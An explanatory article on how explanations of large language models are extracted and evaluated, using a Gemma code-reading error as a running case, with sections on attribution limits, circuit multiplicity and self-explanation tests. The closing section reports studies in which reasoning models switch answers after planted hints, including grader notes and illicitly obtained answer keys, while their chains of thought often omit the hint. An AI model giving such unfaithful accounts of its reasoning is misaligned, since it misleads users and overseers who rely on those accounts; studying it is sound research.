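# Explanations of large language models: where extraction methods fall short and why people struggle to explore the results

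## What counts as an explanation of a language model, and how one is extracted

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. An explanation of such a model is a statement or display meant to show why the model produced a given output. An extraction method produces an explanation from the model, its inputs, its outputs or its internal activity. The word "extraction" suggests that a reason already exists inside the model and only has to be retrieved, a description that fits some methods better than others.

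Explanations have to be extracted because nobody writes the rules by which a language model answers. Training sets the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that govern its behaviour, and reading them does not show why it gave a particular answer. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Wortman Vaughan, 2023) reports that models of that time had hundreds of billions of parameters, or even more than a trillion.

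### How a model arrives at an answer

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates every token's list using the lists for other tokens, so the numbers for a word come to depend on the words around it. The list a layer computes for a token is called an activation. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

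The software usually picks each token with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A careful claim about why a model does something is therefore often a claim about how frequently it does it.

### A running case

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, report a mistake small enough to follow by hand. They gave Gemma-3-27B, a model from Google, a 50-line animation script and asked it to explain the code. The script contained this function:

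```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11, but the range in Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. Math.random() returns a number that is at least 0 and less than 1, according to MDN's reference page *Math.random()*. Multiplying by 10 gives a number from 0 up to, but not including, 10. Math.floor rounds this down to a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a whole number from 2 to 11.

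The mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses. The researchers then renamed the parameters max and min to a and b, changed nothing else in the script, and sampled again. This time the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses. The names don't affect what the code computes, so something about them was affecting Gemma.

At least two explanations would account for the number 9. Gemma may have seen the familiar names and assumed the code was a standard recipe, also listed on MDN, for drawing a random whole number between two limits. That recipe multiplies by the difference between max and min and never returns the maximum, so with 10 and 2 it gives exactly 2 to 9. Alternatively, Gemma may have traced the code correctly as far as "0 to 9" and then added the 2 only to the bottom of the range. A programmer could believe either explanation. The renaming is evidence against a plain slip in addition, since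 the sum is the same with a and b, but the names could still have made a slip more likely.

### Four families of method

Surveys classify explanation methods in several ways. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, separates them by whether they treat the model as a closed box, score its inputs, look for concepts inside it or try to reconstruct its algorithms. Readers who want to know what an explanation is based on will find it more practical to group methods by the material they work from: the input, the model's own words, its activations, or a series of altered prompts. Most of the answers to "why this mistake?" below illustrate the form an answer would take, and only those from the counterfactual experiments at the end are actual results.

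Input attribution gives each word or token of the input a score for its influence on the output. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) places methods of this kind among the early work on explaining language software. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the main ways to compute the scores. The simplest method deletes one word at a time and subtracts the probability of the output without the word from its probability with the word. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the numbers that represent each word. LIME, a widely used technique, fits a simple model to the large model's behaviour on variations of the input and takes the scores from the simple model. SHAP, also widely used, averages a word's contribution over many combinations of other words, using a rule from game theory for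 sharing a payout among players. Applied to randomNum, any of these methods might shade the words max and min dark and leave most of the other lines pale, which would show that the names mattered but not how Gemma interpreted them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes variants that score pairs of words or phrases, and one of those might link the word max to the 10 in the call.

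A self-explanation is a model's own written account of its output. In a post-hoc explanation, the model answers first and then writes a justification based on the question and its answer, so the justification can't have influenced that answer. In a chain of thought, the model writes out steps before its final answer. Those steps become part of the input for everything after them, so they can shape the answer, but they don't have to. For randomNum, the model might write: "I took max to be the upper limit of the range, and limits of this kind are usually excluded." It might just as fluently write that it forgot to add 2 at the top, and the reader can't choose between the two explanations from the text alone. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that the natural-language format often creates a strong impression of transparency.

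Methods that read a model's internal activity start from its activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary; each item is a feature and usually carries a short label in words. An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others on the way to one output token. An activation-to-text decoder is a second model trained to describe activations, or answer questions about them, in plain language. In the running case, the autoencoder might list a feature labelled "upper bound of a range" at the word max, the graph might show a chain of arrows from that feature to the 9, and the decoder might produce a sentence such as "the code defines an interval between two limits". A label or a sentence is a claim that some information is present at that point in the calculation, whereas an arrow is a claim that one thing influenced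 another. All three methods need access to the model's internals, but *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (Singh, Inala and colleagues, 2024) points out that many models are available only through an interface that takes in text and returns text.

Counterfactual experiments need only that interface. A counterfactual is an input changed to see whether the output changes. The experimenter edits the prompt, samples new responses and compares how often the behaviour occurs. The renaming to a and b is one such experiment. Karvonen and colleagues also found that other names suggesting a range, upper and lower, set off the error, while multiplier and offset suppressed it. One renaming on its own would also fit the idea that any change to the script disrupts the error. They conclude that Gemma relies too heavily on what the parameter names suggest. They intend this as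 a claim about behaviour that further edits can test, not as a description of the model's internal computation or the training data behind it. It is still unknown why those names affect Gemma so strongly.

Some explanations belong to more than one family. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked models to make the smallest edit to an input that would change their own prediction. Such an edit is both a counterfactual and a self-explanation, but it may not change the prediction when someone tests it.

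### Faithful, plausible, useful

Three qualities of an explanation do not always occur together in practice, and much of the confusion about whether a method "works" comes from treating them as one.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what caused the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing and understandable a reader finds it. Jacovi and Goldberg gave this distinction its standard form in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), where they stressed that an explanation can have either property without the other and that treating them as the same is dangerous. Usefulness is how much an explanation helps someone do a stated task, such as catching an error. Sun calls this utility and treats it as a separate dimension.

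Suppose Gemma had written that it forgot to add 2 at the top of the range, when the names actually caused the error. This explanation would be plausible, because people make that slip and it produces the same wrong number, but it would be unfaithful. It could still help a user, because it points to the one step of arithmetic that exposes the error. A developer who acted on it, however, might spend a week training the model on addition when the fault lay in how it read names. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems right for the developer, but it is too strict for a user who only wants this one range corrected, so whether an unfaithful explanation is safe to act on depends on the task.

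An explanation can also be faithful without being useful to its reader. A complete printout of Gemma's parameters and activations for this prompt would include everything about the cause, yet no reader could learn anything from it. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, note that raw model weights are perfectly faithful by definition but almost impossible for a person to reason with. Even the short, well-supported statement that the parameter names caused the error is of little use to someone who cannot read code and wants to know whether the animation will run.

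A model can give a wrong answer and still give a faithful account of how it reached that answer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) likewise defines plausibility as being convincing, whether or not the model was correct.

Readers can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but faithfulness is harder to judge because nobody has a list of the true causes to compare it against. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check on an explanation must at least be able to refute it, since otherwise almost any explanation would pass. In the paper's example, a decoder describes the model as deciding to soften bad news. This description is plausible but may be unfaithful, and only a test against the model's behaviour can show whether it is. The paper also adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness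 comes in degrees, so such a check usually produces a grade rather than a yes or no.

### Testing an explanation by prediction

A common check is counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets someone predict the model's answers to slightly changed inputs. An explanation that captures how a model decides should improve those predictions. Chen and colleagues introduced the measure for free-text explanations. In their example, a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If the model answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though "no" is correct.

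They took the changed questions for which an explanation implies an answer and scored the explanation by precision, the share of these questions on which the model gives that answer. They also measured how varied these questions were, since people learn little from an explanation that covers only near-copies of the original question. They found that precision did not correlate with plausibility.

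A precision score has a weakness, however. People can often guess a model's answer from the question alone, and the explanation then gets credit for what the reader already knew. Later studies therefore measure twice. An observer, who may be a person or another model, sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, and predicts the model's new answer. The observer predicts once without the explanation and once with it, and the measure is the difference:

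simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) correct for easy tests by dividing the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible, which is 1 minus the accuracy without the explanation. For example, if observers correctly predict 70% of the new answers without the explanation and 79% with it, the normalised gain is 0.09 divided by 0.30, or 0.3, which means the explanation removed 30% of the mistakes. A value of zero means the explanation did not change accuracy, and a negative value means it made predictions worse.

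In the running case, the test separates two explanations of Gemma's error. Someone who believes that Gemma made an addition mistake will wrongly predict that renaming max and min changes nothing. If they instead believe that names suggesting a range triggered the error, they will predict that it persists with upper and lower and fades with multiplier and offset, which is what happened. But these edits were among those the researchers used to form that explanation, so a fair test would need names they had not yet tried.

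The result of the test depends heavily on which changed inputs the tester picks. Mayne and colleagues take an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea and concludes that the hummingbird is heavier. The follow-up asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, an observer must know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation never mentioned. A wrong prediction is therefore weak evidence about the explanation. Edits that are too small or incoherent cause other problems, so any gain in prediction accuracy is specific to the set of changed inputs used.

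Researchers also disagree about what the gain measures. Mayne and colleagues present it as a measure of faithfulness. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, use the same subtraction but call the result usefulness, leaving open whether the explanations are strictly faithful. Their reading is safer because a gain shows only that the explanation helped in predicting the model. This is indirect evidence of faithfulness, since an explanation can predict behaviour well while misdescribing how the model produced it. Uplift is the general term for how much an explanation or tool improves a user's success at prediction or any other task.

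### Checking an answer and explaining it

Prediction tests also show the difference between asking whether a model's answer is correct and asking why the model gave it. Studies often conflate these questions, which require different evidence.

A programmer can check Gemma's claim about randomNum without knowing anything about Gemma, by running the function a few hundred times and seeing an 11 appear. Running the function doesn't explain why Gemma said 9, though. To find that out, the programmer has to experiment on Gemma, which is useful for predicting which other scripts the model is likely to get wrong.

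An explanation can help a reader check a model's answer and still mislead them about how the model will answer other questions. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. The answer was yes, with the explanation that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. This explanation is factually correct and supports the answer. It also implies that pork belly would be hard to find in Casablanca, but when they asked GPT-4 about that, the answer was no, so the explanation was a wrong guide to the model's behavior.

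The instructions to participants determine which of the two aims a study measures. Hong and Roth told participants to predict what the "robot" would answer and to ignore their own beliefs about the right answer. A study measures checking if it instead asks people whether to accept a model's verdict, as the fact-checking experiment in Sun's thesis does. People who do better with explanations in such a study may have learned about the topic without learning anything about the model.

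### One explanation or many, and for whom

Most extraction methods produce one explanation of one output. Researchers call this a local explanation, and contrast it with a global one, which describes the model as a whole. To understand a model's habits, people have to go through many local explanations, compare them and ask further questions. Chen and colleagues remark that reading a model's explanation for every input is inefficient and tedious. The procedure that found the randomNum error, for example, produced more than a thousand investigations of Gemma alone.

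Someone reading the randomNum explanation needs it to be clear and true, while someone exploring wants to know whether Gemma makes the same error with other functions, whether misleading names also cause errors in its summaries of spreadsheets, and which of a thousand other cases resemble this one. An explanation's explanatory scope is the set of questions it can support answers to. The renaming result has a fairly narrow scope because it covers one model, one script and a handful of names. Making a thousand such results searchable would not widen the scope of any of them, although it could help a person notice a pattern worth testing.

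The scope an explanation needs depends on who will use it. Liao and Wortman Vaughan list the groups with a stake in understanding these models, and distinguish a functional understanding of what a system can do from a mechanistic understanding of how it works. A model's developers need to debug it and decide whether it is ready for release. For example, they would treat the influence of parameter names on Gemma as a defect and trace it, if possible, to the model's activations and training data. Companies that build products on someone else's model often have access to it only through a text interface, and need to know when it fails and whether changing the prompt prevents the failure. Third-party auditors and regulators need evidence they can verify without relying on the developer's word, and knowing how often a behavior occurs across many cases is more useful to them than one vivid example.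 People affected by a system's output, such as an applicant it helped reject, may need to know on what grounds they can contest the decision.

Ordinary users mostly want to know how far to trust an answer, but they are also the group least able to judge an explanation of it. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical diagnosis in which technical vocabulary convinces a lay reader, while a doctor sees flawed reasoning in the same text. In the randomNum example, a confident sentence about excluded upper limits would sound right to people who don't program. Few of them would think to run the quickest test of it, which is to rename two words and ask again.

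## Limits that can be proved or calculated

Some weaknesses of extraction methods can be proved or calculated without an experiment. They are clearest in input attribution, where every score has an exact definition.

### How the scores work

A model might label film reviews as positive or negative, and a review might contain both "superb" and "wonderful". A word's deletion score is how much the probability of the label drops when the experimenter removes that word.

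The gradient for a word is a list of slopes, one for each number that represents the word. Each slope shows how fast the probability changes as its number changes. *Usable XAI* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to turn the slopes into a single score. One treats the slopes as a vector and takes its length, which is never negative and so can't show whether the word pushed towards the label or away from it. The other multiplies each slope by its corresponding number and adds up the results, which gives a score that can be positive or negative. A slope describes only the effect of very small changes, so it may be a poor guide to what happens when the word is removed. Integrated gradients, a variant that needs more computation, adds up the slopes along a path from a neutral reference input to the real input.

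SHAP estimates Shapley values, named after Lloyd Shapley, who published the payout rule behind them in 1953. The tokens are the players and the probability of the output is the payout. For a prompt of n tokens, let v(S) be the probability of the output when the model receives only the tokens in the set S. The Shapley value of token i is

φ(i) = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

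The sum runs over every set S that leaves out token i, and |S| is the number of tokens in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the tokens in S come before i. The second is how much adding token i to S changes the probability. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in probability when token i is added to the prompt, taken over every possible order of adding the tokens.

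Deletion scores and Shapley values both depend on how the experimenter removes a word. Cutting it, masking it or replacing it with another word can produce different scores for the same word.

### Two cues, either of which is enough

Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 1 when the review contains "superb", "wonderful" or both, and 0 when it contains neither. Then v is 0 for the empty set and 1 for the other three sets.

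Deleting "superb" leaves "wonderful" in place, so the probability stays at 1 and the deletion score is 1 − 1 = 0. Deleting "wonderful" also gives a score of 0, so the two words that determine the label both appear to have no influence. The Shapley calculation averages each word's contribution over the two orders in which the words can be added. "Superb" raises the probability from 0 to 1 when it is added first and changes nothing when it is added second, so its score is 1/2. By the same reasoning, "wonderful" gets 1/2.

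Both numbers are correct. The deletion score shows whether the label would change if this word were removed and everything else stayed the same, while the Shapley value is the word's share of the credit for the label. A reviewer who wants a different label needs the deletion score, which shows that changing one word won't help. But the deletion score of 0 would badly mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the model responds to "superb" at all.

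Shapley values can mislead too. Suppose the model now classifies the review as positive only if both words are present. Deleting either word takes the probability from 1 to 0, so both deletion scores are 1. In each ordering, the first word adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each word's Shapley value is again 1/2.

| Method | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
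| Shapley values | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Someone who sees only the Shapley values can't tell whether removing one word would flip the label or do nothing. Gradients follow the same pattern as deletion. If a and b are the strengths of the two words on a scale from 0 to 1, a smooth version of the "either" case is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Its slope with respect to a is 1 − b, which is 0 when both words are at full strength. Integrated gradients averages that slope as both words rise together from 0 to 1, which gives 1/2, the same as the Shapley value.

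The randomNum experiment could have had the same problem, but Karvonen and colleagues renamed max and min together. If either name alone were enough to cause the error, renaming them one at a time would have left the error in place, and neither name would have appeared to cause it.

### What exact scores cost

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires running the model on every subset of the prompt's tokens, and n tokens have 2^n subsets. Ten tokens require 1,024 runs. A hundred tokens, roughly a short paragraph, require about 1.3 × 10^30 runs, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion runs per second.

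Software therefore estimates Shapley values from a sample, for example by drawing orderings at random. In the film review, each ordering gives a word either 0 or 1 with equal chance, so an estimate from 100 orderings would typically be off by about 0.05. Halving that error takes four times as many orderings. A prompt of 1,000 tokens needs about 1,000 runs per ordering, so 100 orderings need about 100,000 runs.

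Wu and colleagues compare how the computation required by several methods grows with the length of the prompt (N words) and the answer (M words). A forward pass runs the model from input to output, and a backward pass works back through the layers to calculate gradients. The last column below applies their growth rates to a 1,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer, assuming 50 steps for integrated gradients and 1,000 altered prompts for LIME.

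| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Approximate cost in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking one word at a time | N | none | 1,000 forward |
| Gradient × input | 1 | M | 1 forward, 500 backward |
| Integrated gradients | steps | steps × M | 50 forward, 25,000 backward |
| LIME | altered prompts | none | 1,000 forward |
| Exact SHAP | 2^N | none | 10^301 forward |

The methods that need little computation are practical to run, but someone has to read their output. They give each prompt token a score for each answer token, which makes 500,000 scores in this example. At one score per second, reading them all would take almost six days without a break.

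Wu and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to combine the scores for all the answer tokens into one score per prompt token. That still leaves 1,000 scores. In Gemma's explanation of the animation script, averaging over hundreds of other tokens could also easily hide the influence of the word "max" on the single token "9". Sun points out that single-token scores also fail to capture words that act jointly. Scoring pairs would separate cases where either word is enough from cases where both are needed, but 1,000 tokens form 499,500 pairs, and each pair would need a score for each answer token.

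### A theorem about scores that add up

Shapley values and a class of related methods can also mislead about inputs that take many values. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves this for scoring methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. It is linear if, when a model is the sum of several simpler models, its scores are the sums of theirs. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The proof also requires that the models come from a moderately rich class, which neural networks easily satisfy, and that the inputs are continuous or take more than a few values.

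Under these assumptions, the scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves. For example, two models might each take a single input, with a reference value of 0 and a real value of 1. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while model B's rises to 2 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. Completeness requires the score to equal the difference between the outputs at the real and reference inputs, so both models get a score of 1. But near the real input, a small increase raises A's output and lowers B's. Reading a score of 1 as "more of this input gives more output" is therefore right for A but wrong for B, and the opposite reading is wrong for A. Bilodeau and colleagues use linearity to extend the argument to models with many inputs.

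The theorem leaves two options open. One is the plain gradient, which isn't complete but correctly shows the effect of a very small change. The other is to decide what one wants to know and then test it directly by running the model many times on inputs in the relevant range. The theorem is a good argument for preferring this kind of counterfactual experiment when the question is what would happen after a change.

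It is less clear how far the result applies to language models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested it on tables of data and on images. The theorem doesn't cover scores that treat a token as either present or absent, because the token then takes only two values, but it does cover scores on the numbers that represent the token. For the present-or-absent case, the film review example proves that Shapley values can hide the effect of a deletion.

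Other proofs concern what readers infer about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects results showing that SHAP, LIME, gradients and integrated gradients all give non-zero scores to inputs with no statistical link to the thing a model predicts. For example, a model might estimate fever from a forehead thermometer whose reading drifts with room temperature. Room temperature has nothing to do with fever, but a good model subtracts it to correct the reading, so it gets a non-zero score. That score is faithful to the model and misleads only readers who conclude that warm rooms and fever go together.

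Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when two inputs carry the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and that their order is effectively random. They checked the proofs by machine but did not test the result on language models. As a remedy, they propose averaging SHAP scores over an ensemble of models.

### Many explanations of one network

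In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of a network's internal workings can pass the tests that researchers apply. They studied circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts and connections that reproduce a behaviour on their own.

The first network Méloux and colleagues studied had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR by checking for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers tried every circuit in the network and, for each one that worked perfectly, every way of reading its units as logic gates. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

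They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for parts that behaved like each algorithm's steps. They tested each match by changing the network's internal values and checking whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. Both algorithms matched perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to map their steps onto the network.

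When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The true numbers are probably higher, because in this comparison Méloux and colleagues searched only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components. Choosing the simplest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one either. These counts come from tiny networks and don't prove a limit for all networks. But networks trained on several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so the counts for XOR can't simply be scaled up to them.

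Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for a second circuit that does the same task as the first. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for the task of choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence. After finding one subnetwork that did the task, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each scored 100% with the rest of the model switched off.

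Another measurement by Chen, Jin and colleagues suggests that the two subnetworks are not spare copies of each other, unlike the two words in the film review. When they removed the first subnetwork and left everything else running, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about what guessing would give, although 1,193 of the second subnetwork's connections were still in place. They maintain that circuits like these are meaningful and have causal effects, and that each is one valid account among many.

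Two different diagrams might also describe the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small Pythia models that had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. The circuits looked different depending on whether the tokens were common or rare, but connections found with one kind of token also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. As a check, they trained small models to follow two rules that relied on different parts of the model, and their method detected the difference. The method can't detect specialisation at particular positions in the prompt or inside a single component.

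*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) contradicts this. It varies the choices an analyst must make, such as the wording of the prompts, the metric and the size threshold, and reports that the resulting circuits are functionally uncorrelated, with an agreement score of 0.0146 where 0 means chance. The circuits' structure was still more stable than that of random circuits of the same size. If Makou and colleagues are right, it mostly doesn't matter to users which of several diagrams a tool returns, but if *Explanation Multiplicity* is right, two competent teams could give a regulator different accounts of the same model. Part of the variation comes from the inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds that even exact causal scores vary from one input to the next in the smallest GPT-2. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a guarantee that a circuit will stay the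 same under limited changes to the data used to find it.

### Many models, and a set of explanations for each dataset

There can also be many explanations because several models fit the same data equally well. Statisticians call such a group of models a Rashomon set. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) extends the idea to explanations. A Rashomon explanation set contains explanations that are about equally true to the data and about equally helpful to a model that uses them to make predictions. Li judges explanations against the relationship in the data, which is different from judging whether they are faithful to what caused one model's output.

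Li proves a limit on any single explanation that simplifies. Suppose an explanation's average error exceeds that of the true relationship by at most ε overall, but by δ within some group of cases. If a share λ of all cases moves into that group, the explanation's extra error is at least λδ − ε. With δ = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.2, that is at least 0.09, compared with at most 0.01 before the move. The theorem assumes that such a group exists and does not address how likely the move is. It also does not rule out combining explanations. Li proves that the set is generally not empty, and builds a system in which language models write, test, revise and then merge explanations. Li tested the system on tabular data such as customer records and clinical survival data.

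For the paper's demonstration, Li generated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula with four factors, trained five kinds of model on them, and calculated SHAP values for each. The number of credit inquiries ranked first in all five models, but the order of the two least important factors was reversed in two of them. This disagreement is mild, and each ranking may be right for its own model. An applicant refused by a bank is dealing with only one model, and a different ranking for another model doesn't make the explanation wrong. The problem arises when a company retrains its model and finds that last year's reasons no longer hold. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a partial remedy for language models, which is to fix the list of concepts before training so that explanations use the same terms after every training run.

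### Why a self-explanation is new text

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that a model's explanation of its own answer cannot reflect the calculation behind that answer if information about the calculation isn't available to the model as it writes. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the software runs the model again, and the model produces the explanation one token at a time, just as it produced the answer. The explanation is therefore new text, not a record of the earlier calculation. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may change the answer but gives the explanation no better basis. Sarkar gives the example of the New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given them were real, and it wrongly confirmed that they were.

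The first part of the argument is sound, but the conclusion depends on the "if". In a standard language model, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so adding text at the end doesn't change the earlier activations. When Gemma explains its range of 2 to 9, it can still use the activations for max and min that helped produce the 9, so some information about the cause is available. The model is not guaranteed to use that information, because training also rewards text that merely reads like a good explanation. Only experiments can show how often self-explanations are faithful.

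A model's account of itself can be true even if it is new text. A programmer who has read about the renaming experiment could accurately explain Gemma's error without any access to Gemma. The argument removes only the presumption that a model's account of itself deserves more trust than its other output. Sarkar contrasts such accounts with LIME and SHAP, whose scores have a real connection to the model's behaviour, but such a score can still mislead, as the zeros in the film review show.

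Sarkar still sees some value in these texts. Someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula mostly needs to know what the formula does, and the model can explain that without any information about how it generated the formula.

### Whose concepts the labels describe

Methods that read activations start from the model's calculation, but people have to name what these methods find. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that the names, and the boundaries between the things named, often come from the people doing the explaining. Their main example is a study by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, of how its model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic's researchers grouped features by hand into clusters with names such as "capital" and "say a capital". Pafla and colleagues see a risk that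 researchers impose human categories on the model and then mistake them for discoveries.

Anthropic's researchers partly answered this argument by also changing features and checking the effect. A label that correctly predicts the effect is more than an invention. But this kind of test can leave a lot undecided, since two incompatible algorithms passed it perfectly in the same XOR network. The argument is therefore strong evidence against treating a set of labels as the model's own, but much weaker evidence that the labels aren't useful.

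Pafla and colleagues argue for explanations that people can act on, using invented scenarios rather than new data. In one scenario, a clinic fast-tracks patients with chest pain who score at least two points: 1 for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised troponin level in the blood, half a point for being over 65, and minus 1 for a clear cause unrelated to the heart. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points, and a raised troponin result brings the total to 2.5. Anyone on the staff can say that the blood test made the difference. A chat assistant then replaces the rule. It gives fluent reasons, but when asked what would happen if only the troponin result changed, it answers that this depends on the overall picture.

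The comparison favours the points rule, even though the rule could be clear and medically wrong. But the rule does provide a stated change with a known effect, which a prose explanation usually lacks. Running the chat assistant repeatedly with and without the raised result could measure that effect too, as a frequency instead of a fixed number of points.

### Is correct prediction enough?

One reply to the results on uniqueness is that an explanation need only support correct predictions, even if many others do the same. Méloux and colleagues take this position seriously, noting that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics assume different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. For someone who only uses the XOR network, "at least one, but not both" and the alternative explanation are equally good, because they agree on all four possible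 inputs. The choice does matter to a developer who wants to modify the network, because the two explanations would lead them to edit different units.

Judging explanations by whether they predict a model's behavior, rather than whether they are true, works better as a defense of circuits than of scores assigned to parts of the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that even complete and linear scores can fail to predict how the output would respond to a change in the input.

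It also matters which predictions someone has tested, as the renaming of max and min showed. Checking every input is easy for a small logic function, but a language model accepts far too many prompts for that. Two explanations that have made the same predictions in every test so far may still make different ones in the next.

### How often the worst case occurs

A proof that a method can fail gives little information about how often it fails. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for some models the scores are no better than guessing, but they do not show that Gemma is such a model on the prompts people write. They also prove a result for the average case, but any average over possible models depends on how likely each model is, and no theorem gives those likelihoods for the models that companies train.

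Méloux and colleagues acknowledge the same gap between their small networks and language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why. In their one larger test, they found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

Researchers could directly estimate how often the two-cue problem occurs. In a 100-token prompt, they would delete each token and then each pair, and count the pairs whose deletion changes the output when deleting either token alone does not. Each prompt would take one run on the full text, 100 runs for single tokens and 4,950 for pairs. These 5,051 runs are practical, unlike the roughly 10^30 needed to test every subset of tokens, but they would miss cases where three or more words can each settle the answer.

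## Experiments on the explanations models give of themselves

To measure how often a model's explanations of its own answers are faithful, researchers need cases where they know what caused the answer. Finding the cause of Gemma's randomNum error took a series of edits. Researchers can skip that search by adding a cause themselves and checking whether it appears in the model's explanation.

### Planting a hint

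Suppose a tester asks a model a multiple-choice question and it answers B. The tester then repeats the question with a hint that favours another option, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the tester treats the hint as the cause and reads the chain of thought to see whether it acknowledges the hint. Questions on which the answer didn't switch to C drop out, because there the hint had no visible effect to report. The result is a rate:

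acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

If 30 of 100 answers switch and 12 of those 30 chains of thought acknowledge the hint, the rate is 40%.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that cues such as an answer attributed to an expert systematically changed models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned the cues. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which companies train to write long chains of thought. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

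The choice of hints and questions affects what such a rate means. *CRoS* (2026) uses only hints that point to a wrong answer, and only questions that the model answered correctly without them, so a switch to the hinted answer is unlikely to come from the model's own errors. Its questions are also open-ended, because a model that guesses among four options will sometimes pick the hinted one by chance.

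But wrong hints may not be typical hints. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Everyday prompts contain many helpful cues, so a test with wrong hints could greatly overstate how often a model reports what influenced it.

### Which way the rates have moved

Young ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints. Five of the hints added text: a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen a particular answer in an earlier conversation, a data tag containing an answer key, a note about what the automatic grader expected, and an answer supposedly taken from a database without permission. The sixth only reordered the options. The five text hints changed 10,276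 answers, and the chains of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

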